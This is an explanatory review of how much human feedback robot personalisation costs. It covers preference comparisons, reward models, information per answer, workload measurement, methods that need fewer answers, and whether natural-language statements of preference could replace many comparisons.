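# The cost of human feedback for adapting robots, and natural language as a way to state preferences

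## Why adapting a robot to each person is expensive

Robot personalisation means changing how a robot carries out a task to suit the person it works for. Engineers can make these changes by hand, but most research aims at robots that learn them from human feedback. People demonstrate the task, choose between options, push the robot or say what they want, and a program uses this feedback to change how the robot moves. This research draws on inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a person's goal from their behaviour. It also draws on reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a machine on people's judgements of its output and is a standard way to train chatbots.

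Robots need adapting because their training usually ends before they meet their users. *Self-Evolving AI for Humanoids* (Nguyen, Raha and colleagues, 2026), a survey of robots that keep learning in use, observes that developers typically train humanoids offline and then freeze them, and that performance can drop with new users, tasks and surroundings. Retraining is slow. *Training Robots with Natural and Lightweight Human Feedback*, Bıyık's overview of his group's research, reports that teaching a general-purpose robot model one new task usually takes hundreds of demonstrations, mostly by people who steer the robot remotely.

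*Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) studies a robot arm that carries a cup of coffee across a table, past a laptop and a seated person. The paper measures four things about each movement: how far the robot's hand stays from the laptop, how far it stays from the person, how high it travels above the table, and how upright it holds the cup. A careful user may want a slow detour around the laptop, while someone late for a meeting may want the shortest path and accept a small risk to the keyboard. Both users ask for a cup of coffee, so the robot can't determine from the request alone which movement is right.

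The same person can also want different things in different rooms. They may want the robot to carry a full cup around an open laptop in the study, but a detour only wastes time in the kitchen, where the laptop is in a bag and the cup is nearly empty. *Context Matters* (Forsey-Smerek, Shah and Bobu, 2025) gives a similar example of a stove, which a robot can pass freely when it is cold but should avoid when it is hot. In the paper, 12 people taught a robot how far to keep a utensil from a person, depending on how sharp the utensil was. Six shared one general pattern, and the other six described five variations on it. For distance from a stove, seven agreed and five had their own variants. A factory default would therefore have suited roughly half of this small group, and the rest would have wanted something close to it.

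### Trajectories, features and rewards

A trajectory is one complete movement of the robot, recorded as a sequence of states (where the arm and the objects are) and actions (the commands that move the arm). In the simulations of Merker and colleagues, a trajectory has 21 points with 109 numbers each, so a single trip across the table is recorded as 2,289 numbers. People care only about a few measurable properties that depend on these numbers, such as speed or distance to the laptop. Researchers call these properties features.

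A reward function is a formula that scores trajectories, and here it stands for what one person wants. The usual choice is a weighted sum:

R(τ) = w·φ(τ) = w₁φ₁(τ) + w₂φ₂(τ) + …

Here τ is a trajectory, φ(τ) is its list of feature values, and w is the person's list of weights. A large positive weight means the person strongly prefers more of that feature. Once the robot has an estimate of w, a planner can search for the trajectory with the highest score, or a training procedure can produce a policy, which is the rule the robot uses to choose its next action from what it observes.

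The formula is convenient because it reduces a person's preferences to a handful of numbers. But it assumes that the list contains the right features and that their contributions add up. A plain weight on distance can't represent someone who wants the cup kept away from the laptop but sees no benefit in moving it to the far side of the room. Forsey-Smerek and colleagues handle this by capping the distance feature, so that distance beyond a limit doesn't count. A preference such as "keep away, but only if the cup is full" requires a further change to the features.

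### What each kind of feedback asks of the person

People can supply information about w in several ways. Each request for feedback is a query, whatever form the answer takes.

| Form of feedback | What the person does | What it demands |
|---|---|---|
| Preference comparison | Watches two trajectories and picks the better one | Attention to both movements, then a choice |
| Ranking | Watches several trajectories and puts them in order | More watching, and memory for what came earlier |
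| Rating | Watches one trajectory and gives a score or a thumbs-up | A steady sense of what counts as good |
| Demonstration | Steers or guides the robot through the whole task | Skill with the controls, and attention to every feature at once |
| Physical correction | Pushes the arm or moves a joystick while the robot acts | Presence, and a quick reaction |
| Language feedback | Says or types a remark about the robot's behaviour | Noticing what is wrong and finding words for it |

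Demonstrations contain the most information per item, but they are hard to give. In *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (Bıyık, Losey and colleagues, 2020), 15 people steered a robot arm from a keyboard, and many struggled; one wrote, "I had a hard time controlling the robot". Even a skilled demonstrator has to keep the cup upright, avoid collisions and watch the arm's distance from the laptop all at once. If that distance varies between demonstrations, the robot cannot tell whether the person doesn't care about the laptop or was busy with the cup.

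More demonstrations do not necessarily improve a robot's model of what a person wants. Merker and colleagues had 12 people give a real robot arm extra demonstrations after a first set that neglected one feature. When participants got no guidance, the learned reward function became slightly worse on average (by 0.018 on a scale from 0 to 1). When the robot first named the neglected feature in a sentence, the same amount of demonstrating improved the function by 0.021. Both changes are small, and the robot always named the correct feature, which could not be guaranteed in a home.

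Comparisons and ratings take much less effort per answer than demonstrations, so the robot learns less from each one. Bıyık warns that light feedback can replace the burden of demonstrating with many more rounds of interaction. Coroiu, Vogt and colleagues (2026), in *A Scoping Review and Experimental Study on Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, make the same point about thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which are quick to give but needed in larger numbers. Dennler, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Improving through Interaction*, argue that research on rankings has concentrated on the final result and neglected people's experience of producing them, which can put people off the robot altogether.

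In the keyboard study, participants also trained the robot with one demonstration followed by 15 comparisons. They preferred this to giving five demonstrations, but did not rate it as easier. Several complained that the computer took roughly 45 seconds to prepare each comparison, which adds up to about 11 minutes of waiting over all 15.

### How much one comparison teaches

To learn from a choice between two trajectories, a robot needs a model of how people choose. The most common one is the Bradley–Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for ranking things by paired comparison. With the weighted-sum reward, the probability that a person prefers trajectory A to trajectory B is:

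P(A over B) = exp(R(A)) / [exp(R(A)) + exp(R(B))]

The probability that a person chooses A depends only on the difference between the two rewards. It is one half when the rewards are equal and approaches one as A's reward increases relative to the other. Because the probability never reaches one, the model allows for people who misjudge, lose concentration or press the wrong button.

Here is an invented example with two features, clearance from the laptop and speed, each scored from 0 to 1. The careful user has weights of 3 for clearance and 2 for speed, and the hurried user has weights of 1 and 4.

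| Trajectory | Clearance | Speed | Reward for the careful user | Reward for the hurried user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detour | 0.8 | 0.5 | 3.4 | 2.8 |
| Short path | 0.2 | 0.9 | 2.4 | 3.8 |

For the careful user, the detour scores 1.0 higher than the alternative, so the probability of choosing it is 1/(1 + e⁻¹), or about 0.73. For the hurried user, it scores 1.0 lower, so the probability is about 0.27.

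Now suppose that the robot doesn't know which of the two it is working for and starts from even odds. This starting belief is the prior. The person picks the detour. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior probability of each set of weights by the probability of that answer under those weights, and then rescales so that the results add up to one:

0.5 × 0.73 / (0.5 × 0.73 + 0.5 × 0.27) = 0.73

The posterior, or updated, probability of the careful weights is 73 per cent. A second, equally informative answer in their favour would raise it to 88 per cent. An equally informative answer against them would return it to 50 per cent, where it started, even though the person had watched four movements.

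A choice between two trajectories can supply at most one bit of information, as Bıyık and colleagues note, because it has only two possible outcomes. A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers were equally likely beforehand. Real answers fall well short of that because people are not perfectly predictable. In the example, the robot starts with one bit of uncertainty about which user it has and still has 0.84 bits after the answer, so it learned 0.16 bits from the comparison.

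The robot learns more from an answer when the two options differ more to the person. If the reward gap in the example were 4 instead of 1, in opposite directions for the two users, the answer would provide 0.87 bits. With a gap of 0.1, it would provide about 0.002 bits, since both users would choose almost at random. Bıyık and colleagues describe a self-driving car that has to learn how fast its owner likes to merge, somewhere between 20 and 30 miles per hour. No passenger can feel the difference between 24.9 and 25.1, although asking about that pair would in theory be ideal because it splits the range in half. Methods that choose queries by expected information gain take the person's uncertainty into account and avoid such pairs.

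The number of comparisons grows so quickly because each answer provides only a fraction of a bit. In one set of simulations, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues used three features and five possible values for each weight, which makes 125 possible sets of preferences. If each answer halved the remaining possibilities, seven answers would be enough to identify one set, because seven halvings distinguish 128 cases. At 0.16 bits per answer, it would take about 44. Richer answers can provide more information. A full ranking of four trajectories has 24 possible outcomes and can provide up to 4.6 bits, but the person has to watch and remember four movements.

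### Adding up the bill

Feedback cost is the time and the mental and physical effort that a person spends on teaching the robot. Set-up cost is the work that comes before any user arrives, such as recording trajectories, defining features or training a model. For time, the two combine like this:

total time = set-up time + users × situations × queries × time per query

Suppose a person makes 50 comparisons at 30 seconds each, which takes 25 minutes. Repeating them for ten situations (a full cup, an empty cup, a guest at the table and so on) would take 250 minutes, or a little over four hours. For a thousand households, that is about 4,200 hours. All users share the set-up time, however, so 200 hours of engineering would come to 12 minutes per household.

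Fifty comparisons and 30 seconds per comparison are both reasonable figures. Participants in Forsey-Smerek and colleagues' study answered 250 queries in sessions of 70 to 90 minutes, with 50 for practice and 100 for each of two features. That is about 17 to 22 seconds per query, including the instructions and questionnaires, but they were judging pairs of still states, which take less time to view than two whole movements. Their ratings of the result improved up to about 50 queries per feature and then levelled off. *Low-Burden LLM-Based Preference Learning* (2026), a study of assistive robots for people with paralysis, needed 153 comparisons to cover every pair of options in a single context.

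A better method could avoid repeating the full set of comparisons in each situation. If everything the robot learned in the first situation carried over to the other nine, the four hours would shrink to 25 minutes. If the robot still needed five comparisons in each new situation to adjust what it had learned, the total would be 95 comparisons, or about 48 minutes.

Forsey-Smerek and colleagues get some of this saving by separating how much a person values something from how the situation affects it, which a plain comparison mixes together. They argue that a hot stove changes how much distance from the stove matters for safety, but not how much a person values safety. Their robot therefore learns the effect of heat on the distance feature once and reuses it whenever that feature appears in a new task. In simulation, it then learned new preferences from a tenth as many comparisons as rival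 methods needed. However, every method in that test had already used 100 or 300 simulated answers to prepare its features. If those answers have to come from the same user, the saving only appears after several tasks.

A spoken remark can also apply beyond the situation that prompted it. *From Local Corrections to Generalized Skills* (2026) describes a robot whose language model, a program trained on text, can turn the complaint "you hit the table while you were moving" into a general instruction to stay at a safe height above the table. A broader instruction covers more situations but will be wrong more often, and the user then has to spend time correcting it.

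### Measuring effort

Time is only part of the burden of giving feedback. Twenty-five minutes of watching videos from a sofa and twenty-five minutes of guiding a heavy arm count the same in the formula, but guiding the arm is much harder for someone with weak hands. Mental and physical effort should therefore each be recorded separately from time.

The number of answers a person gives is a poor measure of both their effort and how accurate the answers are. Coroiu and colleagues put 44 people in a virtual workshop and had them judge whether a robot kept enough distance while they sorted crates. Some answered when the system prompted them, about nine times on average, and others answered whenever they chose to, about five times. The two groups showed no clear difference in mental load or in time per answer, but the unprompted answers reflected how safe people felt far better. Evidence on effort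 is also thin. Of the 20 earlier studies that Coroiu and colleagues reviewed, eight counted feedback, five measured mental load, and ten had fewer than 25 participants.

The standard measure of effort is the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX), a questionnaire that Sandra Hart and her colleagues at NASA's Ames Research Center developed for aviation in the 1980s. It has six scales: mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, effort, frustration and performance (how well the person thinks they did, with a poor result raising the load). According to NASA's manual, people mark each scale on a line with 20 intervals, which gives a score from 0 to 100. They then compare all 15 pairs of scales and choose the one in each pair that contributed more to the workload. Each scale's weight is the number of times the person chose it, from 0 to 5, and the overall score is the weighted sum divided by 15.

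Suppose someone who has just finished 50 comparisons rates mental demand 60, physical demand 10, time pressure 40, performance 30, effort 50 and frustration 70. With respective weights of 4, 0, 2, 2, 3 and 4, the overall score is 54, while the plain average is 43. Many researchers use the plain average, known as raw TLX, because the 15 pairwise choices used to set the weights take time. Users have the same complaint about comparing trajectories. Hart (2006), in *NASA-Task Load Index (NASA-TLX); 20 Years Later*, looked at 29 studies that tried both versions and found the raw one sometimes more sensitive, sometimes less and sometimes the same, and suggested that researchers could use either.

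A workload score of 54 is hard to interpret by itself. Hart found no agreed threshold for excessive workload and warned that the preceding task can affect a person's ratings. The scores are most useful when the same people try several methods in varied order and researchers report the six scales separately. Otherwise, the combined score could stay the same when a method lowers physical demand but raises frustration.

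### What a sentence could replace

Stating a preference in language seems to take much less of a person's time. "Don't spill coffee on my laptop!" takes about two seconds to say, and it names the object that matters and the harm to avoid. The remark can also add the laptop to the robot's list of features if it is missing, which even fifty comparisons scored only on speed and cup angle could not do.

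But the robot can't tell from the remark how much the laptop matters. Both users in the worked example give clearance a positive weight and could have shouted the same sentence, yet one wants the detour and the other the short path. A single comparison separates them better than the remark does. *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026), the source of the coffee remark, uses language to decide which features belong in the formula and demonstrations to set their weights. People can add degrees ("a bit further", "never over the keyboard"), and a language model can try to turn those into numbers, but experiments are needed to check whether the numbers match what the speaker meant. The question for the methods in the following sections is when a sentence can replace many comparisons, and what the person still has to convey in some other way.

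## Training a neural network from comparisons, and ways to need fewer human answers

In the calculations above, someone had already listed the features, so the robot only had to find two or three weights. Often nobody can supply that list. Most people can recognise a good backflip, for example, without being able to say which measurements make it good. Deep preference-based reinforcement learning doesn't need the list. It scores movements with a neural network, a formula with many thousands of adjustable numbers, and adjusts those numbers to fit people's comparisons.

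Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, applied this approach to simulated robots and Atari video games. Later work mostly follows the same loop:

1. The robot moves according to its current policy, usually in simulation, and the program records the result.
2. The program cuts out clips of one or two seconds and shows a person two of them. The person picks the better clip, calls them equally good or declines to compare them.
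3. The program adjusts the reward network to fit all the answers so far.
4. A reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the policy by trial and error so that the robot earns more of the predicted reward. The new policy produces new movements, and the loop starts again.

Step 3 uses the Bradley–Terry model again. The network gives a reward to every moment of a clip, and the clip's score is the sum of these rewards. If clip A scores 1.0 higher than clip B, the predicted chance that the person picks A is 73 per cent, as in the earlier example. The penalty, called the cross-entropy loss, is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the person's answer. Here it is 0.31 if the person picks A and 1.31 if they pick B. The program changes all the network's numbers slightly to lower the total penalty, which tends to raise the scores of moments in preferred clips and lower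 those in rejected ones.

### Why it takes so many answers

An answer doesn't show which part of the clip decided it. If someone rejects a clip in which the arm moves fast and passes over a laptop, the network could lower the score for speed, for the space above the laptop or for the angle of the elbow. Only further comparisons that vary these features separately can show which one mattered. A reward network of a common size, with 43 inputs and three layers of 256 units, has about 143,000 adjustable numbers. The answers don't have to determine every one, but a great many settings will fit any few hundred answers, and those settings can give different scores to movements that nobody has compared.

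The person also has to keep answering while the robot learns. When Christiano and colleagues collected all the answers at the start of training, the program sometimes learned to play the table-tennis game Pong by avoiding losing points but never trying to score, so the rallies went on indefinitely. This happened because the early answers covered only the clumsy play of an untrained program. Robots that handle objects have a similar problem, because people can't judge where a robot puts a block until it has learned to pick one up.

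*PEBBLE* (Lee, Smith and Abbeel, 2021) reduced the number of answers in two ways. The robot first explores by itself, with a reward for reaching states unlike those it has already visited, so that the first clips contain something to judge. The program also recalculates the rewards of all stored movements whenever the reward network changes, so that old experience remains useful. Both research teams answered the questions themselves to teach the same simulated one-legged robot to do backflips, which took 900 answers with the older method and 50 with *PEBBLE*.

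Lee and colleagues ran their main tests with a scripted teacher, a program that always picks the clip with the higher score under a known reward formula. Scripted teachers make large experiments practical, and most of the answer counts in this field come from them. They can also hide how much work a method would require from a person. Hejna and Sadigh (2022), in *Few-Shot Preference Learning for Human-in-the-Loop RL*, point out that PEBBLE needed 25,000 scripted answers to learn to open a drawer, and up to 50,000 for other tasks with the same simulated arm.

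| Method and task | Answers | Who answered |
|---|---|---|
| Christiano and colleagues, simulated robots | 700 | Mostly contractors |
| Christiano and colleagues, Atari games | 5,500 | Contractors |
| Christiano and colleagues, backflip | 900 | The researchers |
| Lee and colleagues, backflip | 50 | The researchers |
| Lee and colleagues, walking and running | 400 to 1,400 | A scripted teacher |
| Lee and colleagues, opening a drawer | 25,000 | A scripted teacher |

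The contractors took three to five seconds per answer. At that speed, 700 answers take between 35 minutes and an hour, and 25,000 take between 21 and 35 hours. Unlike a robot's owner, the contractors judged the clips by a one- or two-sentence description of the task, so their answers reflected the researchers' goal rather than their own taste.

### Starting from earlier tasks

Hejna and Sadigh reduce the number of answers by training the reward network on other tasks first. A network that has already learned to score the opening of windows and drawers should need less help with a door, since in each case the arm has to reach a handle and move it. Their method uses model-agnostic meta-learning, a technique that looks for a good starting point for later learning. In symbols, it looks for the network settings ψ that minimise

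Σᵢ L(ψ − α∇L(ψ, Dᵢ), Dᵢ)

Here Dᵢ is the set of comparisons from earlier task i, L is the penalty described above, and α is the size of one adjustment. The expression inside the brackets is the network after one adjustment on task i. The search therefore favours settings that become accurate after a small adjustment on any of the earlier tasks, even if they are not accurate beforehand. When a new task begins, the program adapts these settings to the user's answers. Each time more answers arrive, it returns to the original settings and adapts them again to the full set of answers. This generally worked better than continuing from the most recently adapted settings.

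The tests used Meta-World, a set of simulated tasks in which a robot arm handles doors, drawers, buttons and blocks. After practice on ten tasks, the method learned six new ones from about a twentieth of the scripted answers that PEBBLE had used, and its success rate was near 100 per cent on almost all six. It used 200 answers for closing a window, 1,000 for opening a drawer and 2,500 for sweeping a puck into a hole.

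The tests with people were much smaller. One user, who already knew the method and the tasks, gave 64 answers per policy for closing a window and 100 for closing a door. PEBBLE never learned to close the window from the same number of answers, but it made some progress on the door, probably because an arm can close a door just by slamming into it. Four people, all familiar with robot learning, taught a simpler two-joint arm to reach a hidden target with 48 answers per policy, and the new method did better for all four. Results got worse when fewer than about 75 per cent of a person's answers agreed with the programmed reward.

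These sessions revealed a problem that had not appeared with scripted teachers. The program keeps several copies of the reward network and asks about the pairs of clips on which their predictions differ most, but the two clips often looked identical to a person. One of PEBBLE's questions showed the arm in two almost indistinguishable positions near a window. A scripted teacher can answer such questions easily because it compares scores to many decimal places, whereas a person can only guess. With fewer than a hundred answers, each wrong guess does more damage.

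Hejna and Sadigh gave users a "skip" option and chose more of the pairs at random (half of them in the window and door tasks). A skipped question still counted towards the total, since the person had watched both clips. Practice on earlier tasks also helped, because the robot started handling objects sooner and the clips became easier to tell apart. Late in training on the window task, for example, users chose between a closed window and an open one.

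#### What the earlier tasks cost

The ten practice tasks had 25 variations each, with 6,000 comparisons per variation, for a total of 1.5 million. At four seconds each, people would need nearly 1,700 hours to answer them. Hejna and Sadigh needed almost none of that human time because Meta-World already has a reward formula and a hand-written controller for every task, so a program could produce both the movements and the answers. But people had to write those formulas and controllers, and there is no equivalent for tasks in a home.

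Even if people had given all 1.5 million answers, a thousand households sharing this set-up work would each spend only about 100 minutes on it. But the saving depends on the new task resembling the old ones. Hejna and Sadigh expect that training a reward network from scratch would be better for a very different task. They also tested the method on a real arm, after training in simulation with scripted answers. In two reaching tests, the arm stopped about 6 centimetres from its target on average, compared with 10 to 13 centimetres for PEBBLE. They had defined success as stopping within 2.5 centimetres.

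### Learning only a correction

An engineer who can't write a complete reward formula can often write part of one. To open a window, the robot's hand has to get near the handle, so it makes sense to give more reward for a shorter distance. Cao, Rogel-García and colleagues (2025), in *Residual Reward Models*, keep such a formula fixed and use comparisons only to learn what it leaves out:

reward = r₀ + r′

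The known part, r₀, could be minus the distance to the handle, which rises as the hand gets closer. The correction, r′, is the output of a neural network that takes the state, the action and the value of r₀ as inputs. This output lies between −1 and 1, a range wide enough to outweigh the known part where the two conflict. In the window example, the known part brings the hand to the handle early in training, so people's answers only have to teach the robot what to do there.

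Cao and colleagues tested two ways of using comparisons to improve a reward learned from demonstrations of a button-pressing task. When they kept the reward fixed and learned a correction to it, success reached 100 per cent. When they instead continued training the original reward network on comparisons, success stalled at 20 per cent. They attribute the failure to the change in training objective, after which updates to the network shrank almost to nothing.

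A correction can work even when the known reward points in the wrong direction. When the researchers reversed the sign of a hand-written formula, the robot still learned to press the button, because the network received the formula's value as an input and learned that lower was better. In another task, a reversed formula made learning slower than using no formula.

The known part can also come from a language model. The researchers gave GPT-5 a one-line description of each task and the simulator's source code, then kept whichever of its five proposed formulas ran best. In the object-handling tasks, this worked better than the researchers' own formulas or rewards learned from demonstrations. With about 500 scripted answers instead of 5,000, robots that started from a hand-written or language-model formula still succeeded at least 85 per cent of the time, while PEBBLE fell below 60 per cent.

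For a walking robot, GPT-5 chose the right quantities (speed, posture and height) but added them together, so a robot that stood still received half the maximum reward. Training on comparisons first had to correct this mistake. A written description saved many comparisons here, but researchers with access to the source code wrote it, and it described the task rather than any person's way of doing it.

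#### When people disagree with the score

Five volunteers tested the method by training a robot to open a window. They gave 400 answers per training run, which would take 20 to 33 minutes at the contractors' speed. The robot learned faster and succeeded more often than it did with PEBBLE.

The screen showed each clip's programmed score as a guide for close calls. Even so, most volunteers preferred the lower-scoring clip in the kind of comparison that Cao and colleagues illustrate. A movement can score well and still look clumsy or indirect to a viewer. Cao and colleagues don't report how often volunteers preferred the lower-scoring clip overall. Seeing the scores may also have led some volunteers to choose the higher-scoring clip, so their own judgement may have differed from the formula more often than their answers suggest.

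This complicates the evidence from scripted teachers, whose answers never penalize clumsy movement. Hejna and Sadigh counted an answer as incorrect if it disagreed with the programmed reward. Some of those answers were probably mistakes, but others may have expressed preferences that a personal robot should learn. The window study has the same gap, because it measured how often the robot opened the window, not whether it learned to move in the way the volunteers liked.

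Real mistakes do a lot of harm, though. When Cao and colleagues had a scripted teacher give the wrong answer 10 per cent of the time, a robot trained with a standard method pressed a button successfully in only 16 per cent of trials. A robot trained with a hand-written formula plus a learned correction succeeded in 99 per cent. When 15 per cent of the answers were wrong, the success rates fell to 2 and 46 per cent respectively.

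### When a robot forgets its task

Personalisation usually starts with a robot that already does its job. A four-legged robot may follow its owner well, for instance, but the owner wants it to stay on one side. *FLoRA* (Marta, Holk and colleagues, 2025) found that showing the owner some clips and retraining the reward network on the answers can destroy the original skill, a problem the paper calls catastrophic reward forgetting.

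They demonstrate it with a simulated arm that has learned to close a drawer. A scripted user wants the arm to approach from the right and gives 200 answers favoring that approach. The retrained network then gives high rewards only in a narrow region on the right, and its scores elsewhere no longer reflect the original task. The arm learns to avoid the left side, but it may push against the table instead of the drawer. With so few comparisons, the network fits the user's preference closely but loses much of what it had learned about drawers.

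The remedy is to freeze the old network and add a small correction to each of its inner layers. A layer is a grid of numbers, W, and the method replaces it with

W + BA

For a layer of 256 by 256 numbers, W has 65,536 entries. B is 256 by 16 and A is 16 by 256, so together they have 8,192. Their product, the correction, is as large as W, but each of its rows is a mixture of the 16 rows of A. The correction can therefore express a simple, broad change such as "prefer the right" more easily than thousands of unrelated adjustments. Engineers call this low-rank adaptation and often use it to customise large language models. B starts at zero, so the robot's reward is unchanged until the first answers arrive. Removing the correction restores the original reward exactly, and in principle a robot could store a separate correction for each member of a household.

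The researchers tested this on Spot, a four-legged robot made by Boston Dynamics. They trained in simulation, using 100 scripted answers that favoured following the person from one particular side, and then ran 20 attempts with each method on the real robot. One of the methods compared was SURF, which adds to a small set of answers by labelling further pairs when the reward network already predicts the answer with high confidence.

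| Result on the real robot | Low-rank correction | SURF | Retraining the whole network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reached the right place | 65% | 75% | 10% |
| Nearly hit the person | 10% | 40% | 20% |
| Average final distance from the right place | 0.59 m | 1.13 m | 0.61 m |

SURF's higher success rate reflects two more successes in 20 attempts, and it had four times as many near-collisions. In a second test, a real arm had to close a drawer slowly. With the low-rank correction, the arm pushed the drawer 2.6 centimetres on average and moved more slowly than with either of the other methods. With a fully retrained network, it barely moved the drawer. None of the methods closed the drawer completely, because its spring behaved differently from the simulated one.

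Preserving a robot's original skill can make it learn a new preference less well. In the simulated drawer task with 200 answers, the low-rank correction kept more of the original skill than full retraining but followed the requested style less well. With 400 answers, it did better on both. Marta and colleagues note that a small correction may not be enough when a preference requires a large change in behaviour.

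This method is the closest in this section to personalisation. The answers express a preference about how to do a task the robot already knows, and giving a hundred of them would take someone five to eight minutes at the contractors' speed. However, no ordinary users took part. The researchers answered the questions for the real robots themselves and report that this made no difference compared with the scripted teacher, but they already knew which style they were supposed to prefer. Training the original reward networks had also already taken 500 to 20,000 scripted comparisons per simulated task.

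### Letting a vision-language model answer

Vision-language models, which process both images and text, can compare clips in people's place. *RL-VLM-F* (2024) describes a method that needs no human comparisons, only a written description of the goal. The program picks pairs of images from the robot's attempts, has the model choose the one that better achieves the goal, and trains the reward network on the answers as usual. *Real-World Offline Reinforcement Learning from Vision Language Model Feedback* (2024) applies the same procedure to movements recorded in advance. The model first writes an analysis of the two images, then labels the pair 0 if the first is better, 1 if the second is better or −1 if there is no real difference. The program discards pairs labeled −1, much as Hejna and Sadigh's users could skip a question. *Enhancing Rating-Based Reinforcement Learning to Effectively Leverage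 Feedback from Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) has the model rate each attempt instead of comparing pairs, and reports that this uses the model more efficiently.

*Preference VLM* (Ghosh, Raychaudhuri and colleagues, 2025) splits the work of comparing clips between a model and a person. The model, LIV, turns the task description and each image into vectors (lists of numbers) and measures how closely their directions match. The program adds up this similarity over all the images in each clip and selects the clip with the higher total as the better one.

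These labels contain many errors, so the program checks each one against the current reward network. It accepts a label that roughly fits the network's prediction. If the network gives the label less than one chance in a thousand, the program treats it as wrong and reverses it. A person labels some of the cases in between, and these answers train both the reward network and a small add-on to LIV, which improves LIV's later labels. The add-on also learns from the robot's unlabelled recordings by predicting which action led from one image to the next. Without that extra training, success rose at first, then fell as the robot's behaviour changed.

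On five Meta-World tasks, 1,000 human answers gave results as good as PEBBLE's with 2,000. LIV could supply up to 29,000 further labels. When the researchers reused the add-on from a related task, for example from closing a window when the new task was opening one, 500 answers were enough. If the first task took 1,000 answers, both tasks together would need 1,500, compared with 4,000 for PEBBLE.

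The method failed without any human answers, even with the filter. This may reflect the limits of LIV, which dates from 2023, more than those of vision-language models in general. The 500 answers still needed would take 25 to 42 minutes at the contractors' speed, which is a long time for a task as simple as opening a window. Ghosh and colleagues don't say who gave the answers they call human.

#### Can machine-made labels reflect one person's taste?

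A vision-language model does what the contractors did in 2017. It reads a short description of the task and judges clips by it. In one of Ghosh and colleagues' tasks, the description was "Push and open a window". The careful and the hurried coffee drinkers from the earlier example want different movements, but they would get the same labels if the clips and the description were the same. Success in these experiments means an open window or a closed drawer, which people hardly disagree about.

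Some preferences are also hard to detect in the images the models receive. A single image can't show whether a drawer is closing slowly. Adding up each image's similarity to the description over a clip doesn't solve this, since the total ignores the order of the images. If images of a closed drawer match the description best, a clip in which the drawer closes quickly tends to score higher because it contains more of them. The resulting labels would then teach the robot to close the drawer quickly, even when the person wants it closed gently.

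A person's own answers could correct this, but the filter limits which pairs they see. Ghosh and colleagues' program asks the person about pairs on which the label and the reward network neither clearly agree nor clearly disagree. If both clearly favour the fast movement, the program accepts the label without asking the person.

The user could instead put the preference into the description, such as "close the drawer gently" or "keep the cup well away from the laptop, even if it takes longer". A capable model could then label thousands of clips from one sentence. These descriptions don't specify how gentle is gentle enough or how much delay is acceptable, so the model would have to fill in those details and the user would have to check them. A fair test would give people with opposite preferences the same task and compare the model's labels with each person's own answers.

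## Asking fewer and better questions

Some of the comparisons in the previous section taught the robot almost nothing because the person saw two clips that looked the same. A robot can avoid this waste by choosing its questions carefully, which researchers call active learning. This is the best argument for keeping comparisons, since each one takes little effort and a well-chosen set can be short. Active learning is easiest when the person's preferences are modeled as a weighted sum of listed features, because the robot can then keep a probability for every set of weights and calculate in advance how much an answer is likely to change those probabilities.

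### What an answer is worth

The usual measure of a question's value is its expected information gain:

information gain = H(answer) − average over w of H(answer | w)

H is entropy, which measures uncertainty in bits. The first term is the robot's uncertainty about which option the person will pick. The second is the person's uncertainty, averaged over the weights w that the robot still considers possible. A question scores well if the robot can't predict the answer but the person can answer confidently.

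The robot is again working for either the careful or the hurried coffee drinker, with even odds. The table adds three invented questions to the earlier choice between the detour and the short path. It also shows the score from volume removal, an older rule.

| Question | Careful user picks the first | Hurried user picks the first | Robot's uncertainty | Person's uncertainty | Information gain | Volume removal |
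|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two almost identical detours | 51% | 49% | 1.00 | 1.00 | under 0.001 | 0.50 |
| Detour or short path | 73% | 27% | 1.00 | 0.84 | 0.16 | 0.50 |
| Very wide detour or path right over the laptop | 84% | 16% | 1.00 | 0.63 | 0.37 | 0.50 |
| Upright cup or upturned cup | 98% | 98% | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0 | 0.04 |

In the third row, the wide detour has a clearance of 1.0 and a speed of 0.2, and the path over the laptop has a clearance of 0 and a speed of 0.87. The careful user's rewards are 3.40 for the detour and 1.74 for the laptop path, and this gap of 1.66 means an 84 per cent chance of picking the detour. The hurried user's rewards are 1.80 and 3.48, so the chance is 16 per cent. The robot averages the two and gives each path a 50 per cent chance, which is one bit of uncertainty. If it knew which user was answering, its uncertainty would be only 0.63 bits, so the gain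 is 0.37 bits, more than twice that of the original question. The question about the cup is just as easy to answer, but it is useless because both users would give the same answer.

Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues introduced volume removal in *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions* (2017) and used it to learn how people want a car to drive. When the robot updates its belief with Bayes' rule, the probabilities add up to less than one until it rescales them. Volume removal picks the question expected to reduce this total the most. With two options, the expected reduction is one minus the sum of the squared probabilities that the robot gives to the two answers. It reaches its maximum of 0.5 whenever the robot considers both answers equally likely, whatever the reason.

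The flaw in volume removal shows up when the two options are identical. Every set of weights then gives either answer a 50 per cent chance, so any answer halves the probability of every set, and rescaling leaves the robot's belief unchanged. Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019) proved in *Asking Easy Questions* that such a question always gets the best possible score under volume removal. The rule had worked in practice only because the search for the best question tended to stop at another pair first.

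The researchers then tested both rules with people. Fifteen participants answered questions about a simulated car and a simulated ball-throwing robot, and 12 answered questions about a real robot arm. Each person saw 15 questions from each rule in random order, without knowing which rule had produced which question. Participants found the information-gain questions easier in all three settings. In the two simulations, they also preferred the movement the robot learned from those questions. Participants had ranked the features in plain language beforehand to make their answers more consistent, so they may have had clearer preferences than a typical robot owner.

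### When to ask and when to stop

Bıyık and colleagues also give a rule for ending the session. They subtract a penalty from each question's information gain, and the robot stops when no question has a positive result. If the penalty were 0.2 bits, the robot would ask about the very wide detour but not about the original pair. They prove that stopping at this point is optimal, because later answers overlap with earlier ones and can't make up for asking a question that gains less than its penalty. Someone still has to set the penalty by deciding how many bits a minute of a person's time is worth.

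An answer can also teach a robot a lot without changing what it does next. For example, knowing exactly how much a person cares about laptops does not help the robot when there is no laptop on the table. *Active Reward Learning from Online Preferences* (Myers, Bıyık and Sadigh, 2023) therefore rates a question by how much the answer is expected to improve the robot's next action. The robot asks only when that expected improvement exceeds a threshold. In a driving simulation, it scored higher and asked fewer questions than robots that asked at random or whenever they were uncertain.

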